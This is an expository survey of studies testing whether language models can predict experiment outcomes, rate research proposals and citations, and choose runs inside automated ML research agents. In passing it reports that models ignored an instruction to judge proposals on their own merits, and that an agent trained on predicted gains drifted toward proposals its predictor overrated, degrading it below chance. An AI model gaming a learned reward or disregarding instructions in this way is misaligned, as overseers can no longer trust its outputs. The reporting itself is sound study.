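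A laboratory can easily correct the overshoot by multiplying Opus 5.5's predictions by 0.8, or by whatever factor fits its own past results. This doesn't change the order of the ideas, so it makes no difference to a team that just runs the top-ranked ones. Bansal and colleagues estimate that Opus 5.5's first choice would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain. The correction matters to a team weighing a predicted gain against the cost of the run, because uncorrected predictions will make some expensive experiments look worthwhile when they aren't.

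### Predicting results in other sciences

Researchers have run similar tests in neuroscience, the natural sciences and social science, and the models' scores varied widely. Much of the variation comes from what researchers asked the models to predict.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues introduced a test called BrainBench. They took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and changed the results in a copy of each, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, but kept the background and methods the same. On 200 such pairs, 15 language models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts.

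Luo and colleagues counted whichever version the model assigned a higher probability as its choice, rather than asking it a question. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they were evidently also using the description of the study. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. A model can therefore score high without reading anything like a scientist does, though high scores may still reflect real regularities in how the brain works.

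BrainBench is easier than choosing an experiment because one of the two results is made up, and the predictor only has to notice that it fits less well. Researchers had also already chosen the study, and it had produced a publishable finding. A model could excel at BrainBench and still be unable to tell which of thirty possible studies would teach researchers the most.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the result itself. Their 405 questions come from physics, biology and chemistry papers that appeared after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, but most require a description or a number. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. Numerical questions were generally the hardest, and turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones lowered the scores. Gemini 3 Pro leads Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard at 25.3%.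 The leaderboard includes none of the models that Bansal and colleagues tested, so current systems may do considerably better.

Despite these low scores, the models could still be useful for choosing experiments, because a chemist deciding which of two catalysts to try first needs to know only which will give the higher yield, not the exact yields.

The models' confidence was no guide to their accuracy, which is more worrying for anyone hoping to skip experiments. The models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated a result as predictable without an experiment. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the probabilities they assigned to the two versions differed more. Luo and colleagues suspect that asking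 a model for its judgment in words is less reliable than reading it from the probabilities, which may partly explain the difference.

The social-science study comes closest to ranking options by the size of their effects. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate how different people would respond to each version of a survey, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), gave a correlation of 0.85 (R² = 0.72). Correlations stayed high for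 studies that were not public before GPT-4's knowledge cut-off, but were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects.

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. As with the machine-learning predictions, a researcher could use GPT-4's ranking of the effects but would have to reduce their predicted sizes. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

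The method depends on a language model imitating the participants and adding up their answers. The model can do this because it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people express opinions and react to messages. In AI research, it can't act out a training run in the same way, so to predict what a new optimizer will do, it has to reason about the run using a much smaller record of how similar changes turned out.

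## Judging proposals by expert opinion and later citations

A team can check a prediction about a new optimizer by training a model with it. But no single score compares a four-month project on how models hide their reasoning with one on how attackers get past models' safeguards, so a team can't check a choice between them in the same way. To test taste on such choices, researchers have tried using expert opinion, the later course of a project, and a paper's later citation count as the standard.

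### Getting experts to agree

To build *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues started with 93 AI safety research proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated those projects, then wrote new proposals to answer them. After several rounds of filtering, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

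Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |

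Discussion alone did not bring the experts into agreement, since agreement fell for judgments with weak or medium confidence. After discussion, the two sides agreed on 68% of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons and about 44% of the other 227. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 79%, even if we treat the comparisons as independent.

The recorded discussions help explain why experts disagree so much. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle whether a technique works in new situations, but not how much novelty should count.

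For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had rated at least two points apart. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers, and one supplied 38, so a high score mostly reflects agreement with a few people's taste.

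To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared ratings of the two proposals in each pair. Each rating came from a researcher who had not discussed the proposal with the person who set the answer. The higher-rated proposal matched the answer 77% of the time, excluding ties. The two ratings often came from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

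The 77% may be too low, because some people give higher ratings than others. It may also be too high, because Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same small set of ratings.

A model could in principle score higher than 77%. Suppose that experts have a consensus view of each pair, and that each expert independently matches it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

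p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to 0.77 gives p ≈ 0.87, so a model that always knew the consensus would match about 87% of the answers.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Claude Fable 5). Even the best score is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would average about 60%. The test did not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did well at predicting experimental results, so current models may do better.

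Some results suggest that Fable 5 was not just lucky. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions. Its score also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. None of the other four models in the main comparison improved in both formats.

On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored only 31%. Both researchers and models were told to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the question, but the models often did not follow this instruction. Their written explanations suggest that they based 42% of their choices on the question for these pairs, compared with 5% for the others. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on the same-question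 pairs, or about three pairs out of 18, but made no difference on average to the other pairs.

Several models' answers also depended on the order of the proposals. Swapping the proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average. Some of that was inconsistency, because asking again in the same order changed its answer by 16 points. Fable 5's answers changed by only about 4 points in either case. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders.

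Models may disagree with experts partly because they weigh importance and novelty differently. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their judgments of importance, which correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) but had little influence on which proposals the models chose.

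Showing the models examples of the researchers' ratings helped only some of them. When given examples, the models often used crude rules based on, for instance, which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

The comparison also favors the experts because they discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone. Nobody measured how well a researcher would do on the final 92 pairs without that discussion. The 53% is not a substitute, because it includes many close calls that the filters later removed. However, the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, much less than a laboratory would normally spend before committing two people for four months.

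An informal trial shows that judging proposals quickly can be hard. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals in the fellowship's selection round. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. None of the reviewers noticed that an AI had written them.

### Choosing the next step in a real project

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a four-month project, such as whether to rerun a failed job, inspect the data or drop a hypothesis. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, tests models on such decisions using real sessions in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. In some, they were trying to find out why a training run kept crashing.

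Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Opus 4.6 did so 55% of the time, Opus 4.7 did so 59% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

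Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The company warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. If a model were exactly as good as the researcher, and the quality of its suggestions were unrelated to the quality of the researcher's, it would win 75% of the time on the worse half of the researcher's choices and 25% of the time on the better half.

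Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Both results are below what a model with judgment as good as the researchers' would achieve, so they are consistent with the models having somewhat worse judgment overall. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's two sets of moments are not the worse and better halves of a researcher's decisions.

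If we take the two figures at face value, we can also ask how often researchers would have to go wrong before the model came out ahead. Let d be the share of decisions that resemble the detours. The model's overall win rate is

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d),

which is above 50% only if d is greater than about 0.68. Skilled researchers probably don't take detours at two-thirds of their decisions.

The judge's hindsight also biases the comparison. The judge had evidence that the researcher's detour had wasted time, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have wasted even more. On the strong moves, the bias may favor the researcher instead, because the judge had evidence that the researcher's choice had worked. Testing both suggestions would remove this bias but require more experiments.

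The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 25 percentage points. The steady rise across the four models makes a real improvement more likely.

Even so, the test mostly covers tactical taste, such as how to find the cause of a problem someone has already chosen to investigate. Anthropic writes that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It also argues that research could accelerate without better AI taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But that kind of progress requires many experiments, so a shortage of compute would still limit it.

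### Predicting citations

Citations provide millions of examples to test judgments against, without the need to recruit experts. They also reflect what the research community found useful over months or years, rather than a few people's opinions after ten minutes.

*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in language models, and measures each paper's average monthly citations over its first 15 months. A language model writes a short description of each paper's core idea, leaving out the results. The models under test compare these descriptions in pairs, and the benchmark turns their choices into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

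Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the real order. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which paper people would cite fastest. Longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much.

This was a hard test, because every paper had at least 20 citations and covered the same narrow subject. With only 38 papers, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.3, so the models may have had a little skill that the test couldn't detect.

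Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results by training models on citations. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, matched by field and date, and the model had to pick the paper in each pair with significantly more citations. In one example, the trained model correctly predicted that a new reinforcement learning algorithm would attract more citations than a method for generating training data, reasoning that optimization algorithms stay useful for longer.

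Like Mule and colleagues, Tong and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it chose the right answer with the pair shown in both orders. Their best model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. The 1.1-point difference between the two models is well within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4 scored higher on computer science papers, 87.5% to 83.5%.

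The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. In 88.5% of pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it picked the one with the higher review scores. Training still helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same professor or papers on very similar topics, so the model learned more than which authors, institutions and subjects are popular.

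What the models read helps explain why these scores are so much higher than those on *TastyBench*. Tong and colleagues gave them titles and abstracts, and an abstract usually reports the results. The descriptions in *TastyBench* left the results out. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its correlation with the real ranking rose to 0.525. The larger citation gaps in Tong and colleagues' pairs probably made them easier to judge too. A laboratory choosing experiments doesn't have an abstract that reports the results, so the 82.7% is weak evidence of how well such a model would choose.

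Citation counts also may not reflect what a laboratory needs. A widely used dataset can collect thousands of citations without making any model better, while a company may profit for years from a training trick it never publishes. The trained model also correctly predicted which paper would get more online attention in 86.3% of pairs, but papers can attract attention because they are fashionable as well as because they are important.

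Tong and colleagues then used a citation-trained model as the reward for training another model to propose ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the ideas this model proposed after training to those it proposed before in 81.5% of comparisons. When a model without the citation training supplied the reward, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from training a model to score well with another language model, and only a smaller part from the citation training. Nobody carried out the ideas, so we can't tell whether they were better in practice.

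*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the memory problem by giving models only evidence from before a set date and asking about later events. One task is to pick which of four papers from the same 2025 conference will have the most citations by November 2025. Letting models search the earlier papers with software tools improved their citation forecasts by about 10 percentage points. The papers were only months old, so these forecasts are about early attention rather than lasting influence.

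Forecasting awards was harder. The models had to place each paper in one of four tiers, from the least selective kind of acceptance to a best-paper award. On papers from after the cut-off, the best of 11 models given tools and a structured prompt scored 33.6%, compared with 25% for guessing at random. Ye and colleagues suggest that peer review is too noisy for awards to be predictable. If so, a low score may reflect noise in the awards more than a model's poor taste.

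### Do highly rated ideas work?

Expert ratings could still be a useful guide if ideas that experts like tend to succeed. Si and colleagues, whose study supplied the unpublished prompting ideas for Wen and colleagues' test, compared experts' ratings of ideas before and after people carried them out. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, with 19 ideas written by experts and 24 by an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher ran the experiments and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

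Reviewers clearly preferred the AI's ideas before anyone ran the experiments, but the order reversed afterwards. All ratings are out of 10, and effectiveness means how well the method performs compared with existing ones.

| Average rating | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
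| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The human lead after the experiments could be chance, because the differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. But scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures that Si and colleagues compared, which also include novelty and excitement. So a shared expert preference, even a statistically significant one, can disappear once results come in. This is a reason for caution about *TASTE*, because its answer key consists of opinions about projects that nobody has carried out.

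The initial ratings also poorly predicted which ideas would do better within the AI and human groups. For effectiveness, the correlation between ratings before and after the experiments was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. Combining the two groups gives about 0.11, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. For excitement, the correlation was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas, so the AI ideas rated most exciting before the experiments tended to be rated less exciting than the other AI ideas afterward.

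Noise in the ratings makes these correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in both sets of ratings came from which reviewers happened to read the project, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.2. Experts may therefore have some ability to foresee success that this study is too small and noisy to detect. But they also scored near chance when their judgments on pairs of published ideas were checked against measured results, which suggests that any such ability is weak.

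The reviewers' comments help explain why the AI ideas fared worse after the experiments. Beforehand, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote that a project would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple baseline or needed too many resources to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that few had mentioned when reading the proposal.

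Reviewers had also given some AI ideas credit for unrealistic plans. One idea proposed having native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the project replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human judges. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main findings.

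An AI trained to predict expert ratings could learn to favor ambitious plans like these. If a laboratory then used it to choose experiments, it would spend compute on ideas that look impressive before they are tested. Training the AI on measured results avoids that mistake, but only for questions that an experiment can settle.

The problem may be larger or smaller in other kinds of research. Si and colleagues studied only prompting methods, which need few resources to test. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may write more realistic proposals.

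## Research agents that predict results before running code

To save compute, several groups have built research agents that predict how well their own programs will do and use the predictions to choose which ones to run. Experiments with these agents measure the quality of the finished work, so the results also reflect the harm from wrong predictions.

Many of these agents build on AIDE, an agent that uses a language model to write code for machine-learning competitions. AIDE drafts a few programs, runs them, and scores each on validation data, which it holds back from the training data. It then repeatedly improves the best program or repairs a broken one, and runs each new version. It discards most of the programs it runs.

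A predict-then-verify loop adds a choice before each run:

1. The agent writes several candidates, such as ten different improvements to its best program.
2. A language model reads the candidates and ranks them.
3. The agent runs only the top one, or the top few.
4. The agent records the real score and uses it to decide what to improve next.

The real run in step 3 prevents the agent from mistaking an overly optimistic prediction for progress. The agent can still miss a good program that the model ranked too low, because it doesn't run the rejected candidates.

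### ForeAgent

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether language models could rank programs without running them. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 competitions. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, while a rule that favored the more complex program was right in 50.8%.

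Telling the model about the data improved its predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.7% when given only the task and the code, 59.0% when also given statistics about the data, and 61.3% when given a report explaining what the statistics implied. Such a report might include a warning that one category is so rare that plain accuracy is a poor measure. With irrelevant context the score was 56.8%, so the model was using the content of the report. Reasoning before answering also helped. In one family of models, increasing the size beyond 30 billion parameters barely raised accuracy.

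Even with real runs, the program with the better validation score had the better final test score in only 72.2% of pairs. Prediction was right 61.5% of the time, which is about half as far above the 50% expected by chance, and it took seconds instead of hours.

Zheng and colleagues then built ForeAgent, which adds this kind of ranking to AIDE. It writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs, and runs one. It uses a comparison only when the model is at least 70% confident in it. On five scientific tasks, with three attempts at each and a 12-hour limit, ForeAgent reached its best result about six times faster than AIDE, and the share of human competitors it beat was 6% higher.

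That speed-up probably depends on how long the runs take, since a judge saves time only if judging is faster than the runs it avoids. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran both agents on ten other competition tasks. AIDE took only 53 minutes per task on average, while ForeAgent took 69. When they replaced ForeAgent's judge with a much faster one, the time fell to 15 minutes, which suggests that ForeAgent had spent most of its time judging.

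### Ranking candidates with the search history

A judge can also use what the agent has already tried. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the plans and code of new candidates, along with earlier programs and their scores. The judge was Qwen3.6-27B, the same model that wrote the candidates, with a carefully tuned prompt and no additional training.

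At each step the agent wrote 15 candidates, the model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran the winner. Foster and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks from research papers. They ran every task ten times, and each attempt had 24 hours on one processor. On their scale, 0 is the worst score any agent has achieved on a task and 1 is the best published result.

The agent averaged 0.711 with the ranking and 0.684 without it on the same budget. With the ranking, it passed 0.684 after about 15 hours, 38% less time. The ranking took about 40 minutes of computing per attempt, and counting that time lowers the final score only to 0.708. The effect is modest, however. On a randomly chosen task, an attempt with ranking beat one without it 59% of the time, and the 95% interval starts just above 50%.

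In another version, the model could run pilot experiments for five minutes before choosing, such as training on part of the data. This raised the average to 0.729, although the pilots slowed the agent down early on. In a separate test on recorded pairs, leading models got 65% to 67% right by reading alone. With pilots, accuracy was 79% after five minutes and 84% after four hours. A little real evidence helped much more than switching to a different leading model. But an agent that runs pilots still relies on experiments, though smaller ones, rather than on judgment alone. Pilots also misled the model when they left out something essential, such as the schedule that changes the step size during training.

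To measure the gain from a perfect choice, Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at every step, kept the one with the best validation score, and counted only that run against the agent. The average rose to 0.748. Choosing by reading alone therefore achieved about 42% of the possible gain, and choosing with pilots achieved about 70%. Even when the extra runs didn't count, choosing among the agent's own candidates could not raise the average far above 0.684, so a bigger improvement would have to come from better candidates.

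### Predicting crashes as well as scores

Many of the programs that agents write never produce a score. Ko and colleagues built MLE-World, a research world model, to predict these failures too. A research world model is a language model that predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 logged runs from 17 competitions. About 52% of those runs had crashed and another 7% had run out of time.

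MLE-World reads a program and predicts everything it will print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. For 1,700 new programs on the same competitions, its prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model tested. It caught every syntax error, since those are visible in the code, but it was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

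The agent writes four candidate programs at each step and uses MLE-World's predictions to choose or combine them. If MLE-World gives a high-confidence prediction for the chosen program, the agent treats that prediction as the result. Otherwise it runs the program. It also runs any program that MLE-World predicts will set a new record, so the final score always comes from an actual run.

Ko and colleagues tried five versions of this agent, each with 12 hours per attempt. Ordinary AIDE spent 9.9 of those hours running programs and finished at the 45th percentile of the human leaderboard on average. The five versions spent 4.8 to 6.2 hours running programs, which is 37% to 52% less, and finished between the 48th and 55th percentiles. There was no sign that results got worse, but the evidence that they improved is weaker because scores varied a lot between attempts.

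With the predictions, the agent wasted less time on crashes and timeouts. This part of the saving has little to do with research taste, because it comes from implementing experiments better rather than from selecting better ones.

The saving also leaves out the time spent on the half-million runs behind MLE-World. If they averaged only one minute each, they took about 8,300 hours. At roughly four hours saved per attempt, MLE-World would need about 2,000 attempts to save that much time. A company that already has the logs could ignore the time spent producing them, but the logs have to cover the tasks it wants to predict. On three competitions absent from its training data, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3%.

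Lee and colleagues argue that an agent should not predict the output. A predicted log comes entirely from the code and the task description, so it contains no new evidence about which program is better. Learning to predict the whole log can even teach a model the wrong thing.

They give an artificial example in which program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each log has one line that reports success and ten irrelevant lines that are positive 10% of the time for A and 90% of the time for B. A crude model that fits a single rate to all 11 lines for each program gives A (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 and B (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85. It therefore picks B, the worse program, every time.

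Their alternative, ForeCritic, only predicts which of two programs is better. They trained it on 5,000 of the pairs from Zheng and colleagues, and it got 79.4% of the remaining pairs right. On the 501 pairs where neither program appeared in its training data, it scored 71.5%, about ten points above DeepSeek-V3.2's overall score. However, the training data included programs from all 26 competitions.

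Lee and colleagues put ForeCritic into three agents. In AIDE and a similar agent called ML-Master, it replaced every run except those of the final program. They also tried a fast judge called Jev, which picks the better program only 56% of the time.

| Agent | Minutes per task, original | Minutes per task, ForeCritic | Average score, original | Average score, ForeCritic | Average score, Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
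| AIDE | 53 | 12 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.499 |
| ML-Master | 62 | 8 | 0.616 | 0.609 | 0.484 |
| ForeAgent | 69 | 15 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.472 |

AIDE was almost as fast with Jev as with ForeCritic, so a short running time is not evidence of good judgment. The scores are meant to show the difference in judgment, but they are hard to interpret because the averages combine all ten tasks, even though lower is better on three of them, and each agent attempted each task only once. The evidence that the agents saved time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that quality did not decline.

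The results from Ko and colleagues also support keeping the predicted output. They had agents start from the same 150 situations with and without it, and the agents scored higher with it under all three methods tested. For instance, when the agent combined four candidates into a new program, the average percentile was 20.6 with predicted output and 14.0 without. A predicted error message can draw the agent's attention to a bug it would otherwise have missed, even though the message contains no new evidence.

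### Training agents on predicted rewards

Predictions can also replace runs while an agent is learning. Reinforcement learning normally needs a real run to score each of the agent's many attempts at a task, and those runs account for most of the cost.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, had an untrained copy of the agent's model predict the scores instead. They still ran about 10% of the groups of attempts and used the real scores to correct the predictions. If the model consistently predicted 0.8 for programs that scored 0.6, for example, they adjusted its other predictions accordingly. They also gave real scores more weight when the predictions were noisy.

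The table shows the results for agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Scores are average leaderboard percentiles on competitions that the agents had not trained on, from two collections, MLE-Dojo and DSBench.

| Agent and source of rewards | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4 billion, predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
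| 4 billion, predictions and some real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9 billion, real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9 billion, predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9 billion, predictions and some real runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Agents trained only on predictions scored two to three points lower than agents trained on real runs. Adding a few real runs took less than 20 GPU-hours and more than closed the gap, using about a third of the compute of training entirely on real runs. The mixture's lead is surprising because real scores should be better training data, and differences of one to three points could partly reflect luck in training. But the mixture was ahead in all four comparisons, so it is unlikely to be much worse than real runs alone.

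### Running every idea

The alternative is to run every experiment without predicting its result. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for two problems in language-model training in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Some of them had earlier found that AI-written ideas seemed better as proposals than they turned out to be when tested, so the team wanted experimental results to guide the search.

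In one problem, a language model proposed changes to the code that trains a small, 124-million-parameter model. The system implemented 80 ideas per round and ran each for up to 25 minutes on eight GPUs. It then prompted the language model for new ideas, some combining earlier successes and others deliberately different. Ten rounds would take about 2,700 GPU-hours if every run lasted the full 25 minutes.

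The best recipe, from Claude Opus 4.5, cut the time to reach a target score from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Human experts have reduced it to 2.1 minutes. On the other problem, improving a method for training a model to do math, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8% on the same problem.

A search that learned from the results of earlier rounds did much better than one that generated the same number of ideas from scratch. An agent that skips runs gives up some of this feedback, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure that loss.

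But running every idea did not guarantee steady progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better recipes in later rounds. When Si and colleagues used the real results as rewards to train an idea generator, its average idea improved but its best idea did not. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were one of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. Si and colleagues did not test whether a predictor could have found the same recipes with fewer runs.

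### Why the savings may not carry over to language-model training

The case for predicting results is in one way stronger for language models, because the runs cost much more. A prediction takes a few minutes, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that training one 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 GPU-hours. If each proposal needed a real run, teaching an agent to propose better training methods would take 25,600 such runs and cost more than $16 million.

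The compute that experiments require also makes it harder to train a good predictor. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments on language models, which used an average of 65 GPU-hours each. At that rate, as many runs as MLE-World learned from would take about 32 million GPU-hours. ForeCritic's pairs came from only 895 programs, and that many language-model experiments would take about 58,000 GPU-hours. A large laboratory could run that many and probably has similar records already.

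But those records go out of date. A predictor can keep using what it learns about a Kaggle competition because the competition never changes, whereas each successful experiment in a laboratory changes the recipe that the next one has to improve. Wang and colleagues give the example of a variant of Muon, a recent optimizer. Similar changes had mostly helped in other training setups, but the variant made the model worse in Nanochat, a setup that already used Muon.

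Predictors can also become less accurate when an agent is trained on their predictions. Lin and colleagues trained an agent on predicted gains, using a predictor that relied on a fixed set of 100 past experiments. The predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing, because the agent had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated. When they regularly ran the agent's top-rated proposals and added the results to the records, accuracy was still 61% at the end. This took 136 extra runs, so experiments were still necessary, but far fewer of them. Bansal and colleagues similarly conclude from their forecasting test that predictions can help decide what to run first but can't yet replace the runs.

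There may also be less wasted computation to avoid. Only 41% of the runs in MLE-World's training data finished cleanly, whereas more than 90% of the ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 ran successfully in the small language-model problem. An agent that rarely writes broken code gains little from predicting crashes. Laboratories already use small pilot runs as well, which gave Foster and colleagues their best results.

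A competition also ends with a score that determines which program was better. A small language-model run is only evidence of what will happen at full size, and Si and colleagues warn that their best recipes may not help larger models. A predictor trained on small runs could therefore be right about all of them and still pick the wrong change for the main training run.

Finally, without a predictor, the agents in these comparisons used little or no judgment about what to run. AIDE runs every program it writes, and the baseline that Foster and colleagues used amounts to picking a candidate at random. A laboratory's researchers already reject most ideas without testing them, so a predictor would save them compute only where it chooses better than they do.

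## Learning judgment from records of past experiments

Researchers get better at choosing experiments mostly by running them and seeing what happens. If AI systems have to acquire taste the same way, better judgment can't simply replace experiments, because a laboratory that stopped running them would also stop improving its judgment. However, a few hundred results might teach a model enough to judge many thousands of new ideas. Two studies from October 2026 gave language models the results of real training runs and then checked the models' predictions against further runs.

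### Adding past results to the prompt

Wang and colleagues took their 2,653 experiments from nine research environments. Each environment has a fixed starting recipe, and each experiment changes that recipe and measures the gain or loss. Five of the environments train small language models from scratch, using recipes adapted from the open models OLMo 3 (in two sizes), Marin, Qwen3 and Nanochat. A sixth trains a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Two others improve an existing model's math or coding, and the last makes a finished model run faster. Together, the experiments took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours.

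The predictor, Claude Opus 5, reads a description of the environment and a proposed change, then estimates the gain. In some tests, it also reads a list of earlier experiments with their results. Its weights don't change, so it can learn from these records only by reading them in the prompt.

Records from the same environment raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains from 0.51 to 0.77. The table also includes a much simpler predictor, a nearest-neighbor rule that predicts the median gain of the most similar recorded experiments.

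| Environment | Records available | Opus 5 without records | Nearest-neighbor rule | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, smaller size | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Math training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Coding training | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Running speed | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The simple rule beat Opus 5 without records in four of the five environments, so part of the benefit comes from looking up what happened when somebody tried something similar. But Opus 5 with records beat the rule every time, which means it also learned lessons that apply to less similar ideas. It needed only 34 records to improve in the coding environment, where experiments took about 400 GPU-hours on average.

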